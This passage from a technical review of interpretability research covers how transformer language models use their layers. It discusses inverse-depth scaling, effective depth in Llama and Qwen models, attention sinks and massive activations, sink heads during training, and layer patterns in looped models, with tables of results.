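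Successful stitching does not identify a unique match for a layer. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that a layer's output works in the other network at any layer up to the proportional depth. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that maps trained only to preserve performance can fail to identify corresponding layers, because they may produce vectors unlike any the receiving network normally receives. Chen and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem by training their maps to reproduce the other model's vectors. Layers can still match well when the networks use different mechanisms. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that rely on different visual cues for the same task but can use each other's representations.

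### Smaller steps in deeper models

If a deep model follows the same route as a shallow one, each of its layers should cover less of that route. Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models of different depths. The average angle for the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/depth, so doubling the number of layers about halved the angle. The first and last layers turned the stream by a similarly large angle in every model. The stretching therefore applies to the middle layers, while the two ends take up a fixed number of layers.

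Smaller steps can still improve the model. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss, with separate terms for width, depth and training data, to about 200 models from an earlier scaling study. The depth term was proportional to 1/ℓ^(1.2 ± 0.3), where ℓ is the number of layers. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicts benchmark performance across 132 open models, even after controlling for width.

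To find out what kind of process would produce such a law, the researchers then trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so that it moved its vectors along a smooth path, the loss of a well-trained student fell in proportion to 1/depth³. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the loss fell in proportion to 1/depth, and neighbouring layers of the student made updates nearly at right angles to each other. Language models resemble the second case, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most middle layers work as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this does not explain why the layers become similar, and looks for the cause in the nonlinearity of attention.

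A diagonal could appear without any stages if the layers act as an ensemble. If every layer added a similar share of the same total update, the stream a third of the way up would hold about a third of that update in both a shallow and a deep model. The two streams would then match at equal fractions of depth even if the middle layers had no particular order. Liu and colleagues do not rule out stages. They consider their results consistent with layers forming groups that have different functions, with each group growing in proportion to depth.

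As an illustration, they gave the 36-layer Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored the original residual stream at one point at a time. Restoring it in either of two separate groups of layers helped the model recover "Seattle". The earlier group seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and the later one to select the city. If the stages are universal, groups like these should keep their relative depth as models grow, but one prompt in one model can't show whether they do.

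Stretching also happens when a task needs only a fixed number of steps. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained transformers on artificial languages with a four-level grammar. The best way to predict the next token takes seven sequential steps, first inferring the grammatical levels from the bottom up, then working back down to the next token. Two languages can share their upper levels and differ in the lower ones, like translations of the same sentence, so the representations of translated sentences should be most similar in the middle layers. The trained models showed this pattern, and those with more than seven layers had the same profile stretched over their depth.

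A deep model can therefore spread a computation over all its layers even when it could finish earlier. Csordás and colleagues' diagonal doesn't necessarily mean that a deeper model can't do anything new, since training may not have required it. Doshi and colleagues' experiments are also a reason not to assume a universal sequence. A shorter, five-step method works for the same languages, and whether a trained transformer resembled this method or the longer one depended on how much training data it had and how often the data mixed the languages.

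### A change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues also looked for boundaries within a single model. Most of these experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and only ten questions from GSM8K, the set of math word problems. They started with the size of each layer's update relative to the stream it enters:

‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

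They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases part of the stream's content, and a positive value that it strengthens that content. The value was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative in the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle. The researchers point out that this interpretation is loose, because a layer that erases one feature and writes another will show only the erasure.

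A further test skipped one layer, s, and measured how much the update of each later layer changed. If c(l) is the normal update of layer l and c′(l) is its update after the skip, the effect is

‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a layer might matter only for a rare computation. Layers in the first half strongly affected those above them, while layers in the second half affected each other much less. But skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's output about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers evidently matter for the prediction but seldom use each other's results.

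To separate a layer's effect on current tokens from its effect on future ones, they skipped the layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect only after that position. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. The last layer therefore cannot affect later tokens. But this does not explain a drop at the middle, where about 40 attention sublayers remain above.

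The experiment suggests that late layers rarely prepare information for later tokens to use, the way a previous-token head does for an induction head. Late attention heads can still contribute to the prediction at their own position. The name movers of GPT-2 small do this at the position where the model makes its prediction, so skipping them at earlier tokens should do little harm to later ones.

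At about the same depth, near the middle of the model, the logit lens's prediction began to approach the final output quickly, and its top five tokens increasingly matched the final five. The cosine similarity also changes sign earlier in the model, so its sign alone would be weak evidence for a boundary near the middle. The evidence for that boundary is that several measures change there together.

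Csordás and colleagues consider these interventions better evidence than the attention patterns behind part of the four-stage hypothesis. Lad and colleagues found that heads attend less to the previous five tokens as depth increases. Csordás and colleagues object that later heads may be attending to tokens further back or to a broader set of tokens, so the decline does not show that the model has stopped gathering context. They add that the contribution of attention relative to the MLPs fell only gradually in that study. The criticism weakens one argument for the early stages but does not affect the neuron counts, or the swaps that placed a boundary near the middle of two other models.

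The drop near the middle also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. A drop fixed around layer 16 would be near the middle of the 8B model but in the first seventh of the 405B model. Within this family, the boundary therefore scales with depth, over a much wider range of depths than Lad and colleagues' models cover.

Qwen3 32B is an exception. Its early layers contributed less than its late ones and did not seem to build on each other's results from previous tokens. The model started to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moved most of it. So models with the same basic architecture can use their depth quite differently.

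### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps within one pass, later steps have to run in later layers. Harder problems should then depend more on the upper part of the stack. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. This is the average layer weighted by importance, much like the measure that Tenney and colleagues used for BERT. The researchers computed it for questions from MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of linked facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

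The test used only 20 questions per level, so it could have missed a small effect. The answers were also several tokens long, so the model could have spread its steps over those tokens without needing more layers in any single pass. Difficulty levels that reflect human effort also may not match the number of steps a transformer needs.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They wrote short family stories that require the model to combine 2 to 10 relationships and answer with one word. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". They applied the logit lens at every layer, using 100 stories for each number of relationships.

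In the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. Most smaller models didn't show this gap, but they solved the task poorly. In a second test, the researchers changed one relationship in a story and traced where the information about it went. In longer stories, this information left the original word at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for adaptive depth in these models limited.

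The effect was clearer when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. The models then solved longer stories in later layers, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. With a lighter method that changed only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and solved stories of all lengths at about the same depth. A transformer can evidently learn to use more layers for harder problems, but the need to model ordinary text may leave few layers free for this.

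In the same study, the logit lens began to return family relationships about two-thirds of the way up every model. The exact fraction varied between model families and was lowest in Phi-4 and highest in the Qwen2.5 models. Curth and colleagues suggest that training causes the difference, since the architectures are similar.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, also found that easier predictions appear earlier. In four models with 32 or 48 layers, the tuned lens showed function words and punctuation becoming the top-ranked prediction well before nouns and verbs did. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first one took the most layers. On multiple-choice questions, the models identified the valid options in the first half of their layers and chose between them in the second.

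However, the result for function words has a simpler explanation. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, and later layers changed almost 80% of these predictions. A default prediction of a common word will often be right when the next token is "the", even if the model has not used the context. The order in which parts of a factual answer appear is harder to explain this way.

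These findings do not directly contradict the flat depth score, which measures which layers affect later tokens rather than when the lens can read an answer. An answer can become readable early without changing which layers the rest of the text depends on.

### Why late layers might contribute less

One explanation is that the residual stream grows with depth. In the models discussed here, each sublayer normalises its input but not the stream, a design called pre-layer normalisation. At the start of training, each sublayer's output has about the same expected size, while the stream grows with every addition. If the updates all had length u and pointed in unrelated directions, the stream would be about u√l long after l layers. Layer l's update would then be roughly 1/√l as long as the stream, which is 0.32 at layer 10 and 0.16 at layer 40. Later layers could make up for this with larger weights,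 but most training methods penalise large weights.

Residual growth should produce a smooth decline that depends on the layer number. Csordás and colleagues instead found a sharp drop near the middle of three Llama models with very different depths. Growth may make late layers weaker in general, but it does not explain where the drop occurs.

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, look for the cause in how layers learn. Training adjusts each layer using a gradient, which describes how a small change in the stream would affect the loss. In a model with N layers, the gradient at layer l is

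g(l) = g(N) + Σ J(k)ᵀ g(k+1), summed over k from l to N − 1

where J(k) describes how the update of layer k responds to a change in its input. Every layer from l upwards contributes a term, so early layers receive a signal made up of many parts and the last layers receive one with very few. Ahmad and colleagues call this gradient fan-in asymmetry. They argue that the variety of the signal matters more than its strength.

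They tested the idea on models they trained from scratch, with up to 1.2 billion parameters. In a 16-layer transformer, removing a layer tended to do more damage if that layer had received larger gradients during training (a rank correlation of 0.62). Rescaling the gradients so that every layer received the same amount made the late layers less useful. In an eight-layer model, they then ran the last four layers two, three, three and five times in a row with shared weights. This raised the number of terms for those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20, and the late layers became more important than the early ones.

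The last experiment is confounded because a layer that runs five times also does more of the model's computation, so removing it should do more damage regardless of the gradient it received. Amplified gradients can also make training unstable, which could explain the result of the rescaling experiment.

Unlike residual growth, fan-in scales with total depth. The number of terms falls linearly from the first layer to the last, so in a model of any depth it is about half its initial value at the middle layer. A linear decline has no sharp drop in the middle, so this explanation is also incomplete. Neither account fits Qwen3 32B, which has the same kind of normalisation and residual connections but relies more on its late layers than its early ones.

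### Effective depth in the Qwen2.5 family

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) measured where the change near the middle occurs so that they could compare models. They defined this effective depth in three ways: the layer where the cosine similarity between updates and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, with relative depths in brackets.

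| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.74) | 22 (0.81) | 23 (0.85) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 (0.74) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 (0.68) | 41 (0.87) | 45 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The layer found by the cosine measure sits at a nearly constant fraction of model depth. It rises from 20 to 46 as the models get deeper, while its relative depth stays between 0.68 and 0.74. The logit lens measures give later layers, which move higher from the 1.5B to the 7B model even though both models have the same number of layers. Width or some other difference must cause that shift, so someone comparing models by parameter count alone could mistake it for an effect of depth.

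The change also comes at a higher fraction of the depth than in the Llama models, where it comes near the middle. A boundary that scales with depth within one model family can therefore fall at a different fraction of the depth in another.

Hu and colleagues describe the layers above the boundary as ineffective, meaning that they do not compose new features. Layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues and by Song and colleagues show that models still need these layers.

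Training a model to reason at length did not move the boundary consistently. Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 models with versions fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On the AIME24 competition problems, the boundary by the cosine measure was at layer 30 in both 14B models. In the reasoning model it was three layers later at 32B but two layers earlier at 1.5B and 7B. The researchers suggest that these models improve by reasoning over more tokens, without deeper computation for each one.

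The measures are unstable, as the researchers acknowledge. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure gives layer 1 on GSM8K but layer 24 on AIME24. For a 7B model trained on mathematics, the cosine measure gives layer 11 on GSM8K and layer 16 on the other two tasks.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the boundary does not depend on task difficulty. In their instruction-tuned models, the cosine measure puts it three to five layers later on GSM8K than on the common-sense questions of HellaSwag. But AIME24 is far harder than GSM8K, and its boundary comes one to three layers earlier. The kind of text seems to shift the boundary slightly.

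## A three-stage account based on attention sinks

Measures of effective depth find a boundary from the layers' updates and predictions, whereas *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of the residual stream vector at the first token. In most language models, this vector suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the vectors at other tokens. It stays much longer through most of the stack, and the lengths become similar again near the end. The paper proposes that these two changes divide inference into three stages.

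| Stage | Relative depth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0 to 0.20 | Heads spread their attention widely and gather context |
| Compression | 0.20 to 0.85 | Most heads attend to the first token, whose vector dominates the representation |
| Refinement | 0.85 to 1 | Vectors reach similar lengths, and heads attend to specific positions |

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

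The extra length comes from extreme values in a few coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they turn the first token into an attention sink:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards one particular direction.
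2. The MLP of an early layer strongly amplifies vectors that point in that direction. It adds extreme values to a few coordinates of the first token's stream.
3. The next layers make much smaller updates to these coordinates, so the extreme values remain.
4. When an attention sublayer normalises its input, the extreme coordinates crowd out all the others, so the normalised vector is almost the same in every text.
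5. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match it better than they match ordinary keys, so these heads attend to the first token by default.

The value vector at the first token is close to zero, so a head that attends there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the model uses sinks to stop mixing information between tokens once it has gathered enough context. The sink depends on the token's position rather than its identity. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that over 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

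Within each layer, attention runs before the MLP, so a massive activation written by layer 1's MLP can attract attention only from layer 2 onwards. This matches a finding in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) that in Llama 2, the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives both jump at around layer 2.

### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

To measure compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix X, with one row per token. The singular values σ(j) of X measure how much of it lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each squared singular value by their sum gives shares p(j) that add up to 1. The entropy is

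H(X) = −Σ p(j) × log p(j)

It is zero if all the vectors lie along one line. If they spread evenly over 100 directions, it is 6.6 bits.

The researchers proved that a massive activation must lower this entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with the first. Then the largest share is at least

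(M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. M is then a million and R is 99, so one direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total even if α is zero. The entropy is at most about 0.002 bits.

In this example, the entropy would be close to zero even if the other 99 vectors were all at right angles to each other. A low value therefore shows only that one row dominates the matrix, not that the model has discarded information about the other tokens.

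### Removing the MLP output

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 7,500 GSM8K questions. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. When the first token's vector grew from one layer to the next, the entropy fell (the changes had a correlation of −0.9), and the share of sink heads tended to rise one layer later (a correlation of 0.58). Three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed similar patterns on a single question.

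To test whether the massive activation causes both effects, the researchers removed only the MLP's output at the first token. In Llama 3 8B, removing it in layer 0 kept the first token's vector within twice the length of the others. The share of sink heads fell from 85–100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Other models build up the activation over several layers, so the researchers had to intervene in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2 7B, and in layers 0 and 5 to 7 of Pythia 410M. They acknowledge that some models kept their sinks even when the compression disappeared.

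A model can also learn to form sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, with different kinds of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each sublayer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
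| After each sublayer, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All four models predict text about equally well, and the sinks remain when the extreme values shrink or disappear. Adding a gate to each head, controlled by the current token's vector, also removed the sinks, with little increase in perplexity. The compression stage therefore seems to result from the standard design, and a model can work without it.

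### Where the middle stage begins and ends

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also identified which layers write the massive activations and which later layers cancel them by writing the opposite values. The table converts their layer numbers to count from 0.

| Model | Layers | Activation appears | Relative depth | Activation cancelled | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 1 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.97 |
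| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 3 | 0.08 | 38, 39 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3, 4 | 0.11, 0.15 | 26, 27 | 0.96, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 4 | 0.09 | 44 to 47 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 6 | 0.17 | 34, 35 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 39 | 1.00 |

In the Qwen models, the middle stage starts at roughly the same layer number as depth increases. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to the 64-layer Qwen2.5 32B, where the jump comes only one layer later than in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B. If the jump came at a constant fraction of depth, it would be about four to five layers later. The two Llama 2 models fit a constant layer less well, and the starting layer also differs between families. A boundary at 0.20 is therefore an upper limit for these models rather than a typical position.

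Where the stage ends depends on how one defines its end. The extreme values disappear only in the last one to four layers, later than 0.85 of the depth. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare the first token's length with the lengths of the other tokens, which start to rise at 40% to 60% of the depth. So the first token can stop dominating the representation before any layer cancels its extreme values.

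Studies also report different starting layers. Shi and colleagues place the largest jump in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 6, whereas the intervention in Llama 3 8B worked at layer 0. These are different releases, and an activation that grows over several layers can be triggered at an early layer and jump most at a later one. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the same imbalance arises because the early layers shorten the other tokens' vectors.

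### Sink heads by layer during training

If sinks mark the middle stage, the number of sink heads in each layer should show where that stage begins and ends. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted them at up to ten points in the training of the 16-layer models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu counted a head as a sink if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times a baseline and stood out more than any other pattern tested. The table gives the counts for two of the models, with the number of training tokens at the top.

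| Layer | Pythia 1B, 6B tokens | 21B | 300B (final) | OLMo 1B, 117B tokens | 264B | 3,048B (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 15 |
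| 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 15 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| 13 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| 14 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Layers 0 and 1 had no sink heads at any checkpoint of any of the three models. Xu concludes that the architecture rules out sinks in these layers. If sinks depend on a massive activation, the order of sublayers explains why layer 0 has none, because no MLP has run before its attention. It doesn't explain why layer 1 has none, since its attention could use a massive activation from the MLP in layer 0.

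Xu describes sinks as forming in the middle layers and spreading outwards. That fits Pythia 1B, where the earliest sinks appeared in layers 6 to 14, and OLMoE, where they appeared in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13. In OLMo 1B, the first large group appeared in layers 3 to 5, which are only loosely in the middle. In all three models, the lower edge of the sink region moved towards the input as training continued. OLMoE had no sink in layer 2 until about halfway through training. The layer where the stage starts therefore depends on how long a model has trained as well as on its design.

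The upper edge is less clear. In OLMo 1B, all heads in layer 13 (0.87) are still sinks at the end of training, and only the last layer shows a large drop. In Pythia 1B, the decline is gradual and starts at layer 12.

In the two models trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, induction heads formed well before sinks became common. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 264 billion for half of its heads to become sinks. The figures for OLMoE are 20 billion and 419 billion. The gap is smaller if the milestone is 10% of heads, which OLMoE had reached by 41 billion tokens. In Pythia 1B, the induction heads appear at the same checkpoint as the 10% milestone. Induction can evidently work before most heads have become sinks, so it does not need a fully developed compression stage.

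Sinks don't stop induction in the middle layers either. In the final models, every layer with an induction head also has sink heads, and a single head can be both. All eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B count as sinks, including 4.4, its strongest induction head. A head may attend to the first token by default and still copy when the text contains a repeat. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues similarly found that sink strength in the middle layers varies with the text.

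Some induction heads lost that role during training. Three early ones in Pythia 1B became sinks, and by the end of training, removing them no longer harmed induction. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads, 7.15 and 6.1, came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Removing 6.1 still reduced induction accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, so a search that scores only the induction pattern can miss heads that the circuit depends on.

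### Early heads that most tasks need

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that matter for only one ability, such as arithmetic. They ablated many random sets of heads and used regression to estimate each head's effect. In five of six models, they also found heads that mattered for many abilities, all in layers 0 and 1. The table shows how zeroing some of these heads changed accuracy, in percentage points.

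| Model | Head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
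| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, though models could often still swear and rhyme without them. Without head 1.29, Llama 3.1 8B repeated one sentence of its working on maths problems. On one coding benchmark, it kept writing the same prime-testing function, whatever the task. The result for Qwen2.5 7B agrees with Venkatesh's finding that the model's most important head for the indirect-object task is in layer 0.

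Head 0.31 of Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text token. Xu never found this pattern in layer 0 of three other models, but this head shows that the architecture does not always rule it out. A head could recognise the start-of-text token without a massive activation because the token always has the same embedding. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help sinks form later, but did not test this.

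### Detokenization, sink formation or both?

Lad and colleagues treat the first layer (layer 0) as an extension of the embedding and say that most word pieces are joined just after it. Their example of a subjoiner head, from Pythia 2.8B, is in layer 2. So even on their account, the catastrophic damage from deleting layer 0 is weak evidence for detokenization.

Sinks are another possible explanation for why Lad and colleagues saw attention to nearby tokens decline. A head's attention adds up to 1, so when most of it shifts to the first token, less is left for nearby tokens. Oskin's census, which excluded sinks, found almost no decline, though only for a broad group of nearby tokens. The subjoiner heads are better evidence for detokenization than this decline because their attention depends on whether the tokens form a word.

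An experiment by Shi and colleagues directly supports the sink explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and then set the first token's input to attention to zero in the layers after the massive activation appears. They left layer 0 intact, so any damage had to come from losing access to the first token.

| Model | MMLU | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first token intact | 53.8% | 80.3% | 86.7% |
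| First token zeroed after fine-tuning | 27.7% | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| First token zeroed during fine-tuning as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 85.1% |

Accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A trained model can therefore fail when it loses its sink, even if its early layers work normally. Fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy, so the model failed because it had come to rely on the sink, not because the tasks require one.

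In Llama 3 8B, layer 0 both completes the embedding and starts the massive activation, so deleting it would disrupt both. In other models, the two happen in different layers. The massive activation in Pythia 410M jumps at layer 5, but layer 0 is still the layer whose deletion is catastrophic. Attention sinks are therefore unlikely to fully explain the damage from deleting layer 0 in Pythia, although that layer also contributes to the massive activation.

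Qwen3 8B gives the clearest sign that a model can have a fragile layer where the massive activation forms, in addition to a fragile first layer. Its massive activation appears in layer 6, which Song and colleagues found especially important for GSM8K and where Westerhoff and colleagues found their first boundary. Neither study tested whether the attention sink caused its result.

The universal heads might supply local context, or they might help create the massive activation. Joining word pieces should matter for rhyming, but the combined score for swearing and rhyming often barely changed, which counts against the first explanation. The second is possible because every head attends to the first token at the first position, whatever it does elsewhere, so removing any head changes the linear map that prepares the activation. Skipping layer 0 only at the first token, and then only at the other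 tokens, would help separate the two explanations.

### Three stages beside four

| | Four stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Early boundary | After the first few layers | Where the massive activation appears |
| Boundary near the middle | Features start to become predictions | None |
| Late boundary | About 0.90 | About 0.85 |
| Early attention | Mostly nearby tokens | Spread over many tokens |
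| Late signature | More suppression neurons | Similar vector lengths and attention to specific positions |

The two proposals agree best near the end of the stack. Prediction neurons peak at a depth of about 0.85, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues start their last stage, and suppression neurons increase soon after. The early boundaries are also close, but they don't have to coincide, because the model can combine word pieces before or after the massive activation forms.

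The accounts disagree most about the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy in the larger models stayed nearly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth, then rose sharply. This is close to the point where Lad and colleagues put the start of prediction ensembling and where Csordás and colleagues found a change in the Llama models. The data from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore show a boundary, but their proposal does not count it as a new stage because the massive activation neither appears nor disappears at that point.

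Both proposals can explain why information about meaning is easiest to read in the middle layers. Classifiers trained on each layer's vectors to answer the same kinds of question did best between 25% and 75% of the depth, much like the Word-in-Context probes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to compression, and Lad and colleagues to the gradual construction of features. Testing models that do not compress could distinguish these explanations. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent compression in the looped models it studied.

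Late attention patterns are less universal than the three-stage account suggests. In the last layers of models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found more heads that attend to the current or previous token. Bloom 1.7B, which lacks these embeddings, returned to spreading its attention widely. The late previous-token heads also sit too deep in the model to provide input to most induction heads, so the same attention pattern probably serves different purposes in early and late layers.

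## Models that loop or copy their layers

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once, at a fixed position. If a layer behaves differently from its neighbours, the cause could be its weights or the amount of processing before it. Looped and depth-grown models help to separate these explanations. A looped model runs the same layers several times in one forward pass. A depth-grown model starts training with a few layers and gets deeper by copying them, so layers at different depths start out with the same weights.

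### Virtual layers

Blayney and colleagues call each run of a layer a virtual layer. Many looped models have prelude layers that run once at the start, a block that runs repeatedly, and coda layers that run once at the end. A model with p prelude layers, k layers in a block that runs r times, and c coda layers has p + k + c distinct layers and p + k × r + c virtual layers. The table describes the four models in the main comparison.

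| Model | Prelude, loop, coda | Passes in training | Virtual layers | Normalises the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 96 | After each pass |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | 132 | In every layer |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 200 | No |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | 60 | No |

Retrofitted Llama started from the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, which has no loops, while the other three models were trained with loops from the start. All except Ouro use input injection, which feeds the prelude's output into the loop at the start of every pass.

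These models make it easy to tell whether the three stages that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose depend on a layer's position in the total virtual depth or on its weights. If the stages took up fixed fractions of that depth, Ouro would mix information between tokens during roughly its first 19 virtual layers and refine its prediction only in the last 15. If they depend on the weights, they should recur in all four passes.

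### The mixing score

To locate the stages, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For a text of T tokens, the mixing score of a head is

(1/(T − 1)) × Σ H(A(i)) / log(i), summed over i from 2 to T

where A(i) lists the shares of attention that token i gives to itself and the tokens before it, and H is the entropy of those shares. The largest possible entropy at position i is log(i), so a head that always spreads its attention evenly scores 1. A head that always attends to a single token scores 0. If token 16 divides its attention equally between two tokens, that position contributes log 2/log 16, or 0.25. The sum leaves out the first token because it can attend only to itself.

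The researchers averaged the score over the heads in each layer and over 256 GSM8K questions with their solutions. An attention sink, a previous-token head and a head that attends to the current token can all score close to 0. Two models with matching scores therefore concentrate their attention at the same depths, but may have different types of head there.

### A full cycle in every pass

In all four models, the mixing pattern repeated with each pass instead of stretching over the whole run. To compare this pattern with an ordinary model's, the researchers matched the prelude, one pass and the coda to the ordinary model's layers by relative depth. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of mixing scores, averaged over passes.

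| Looped model | Ordinary model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

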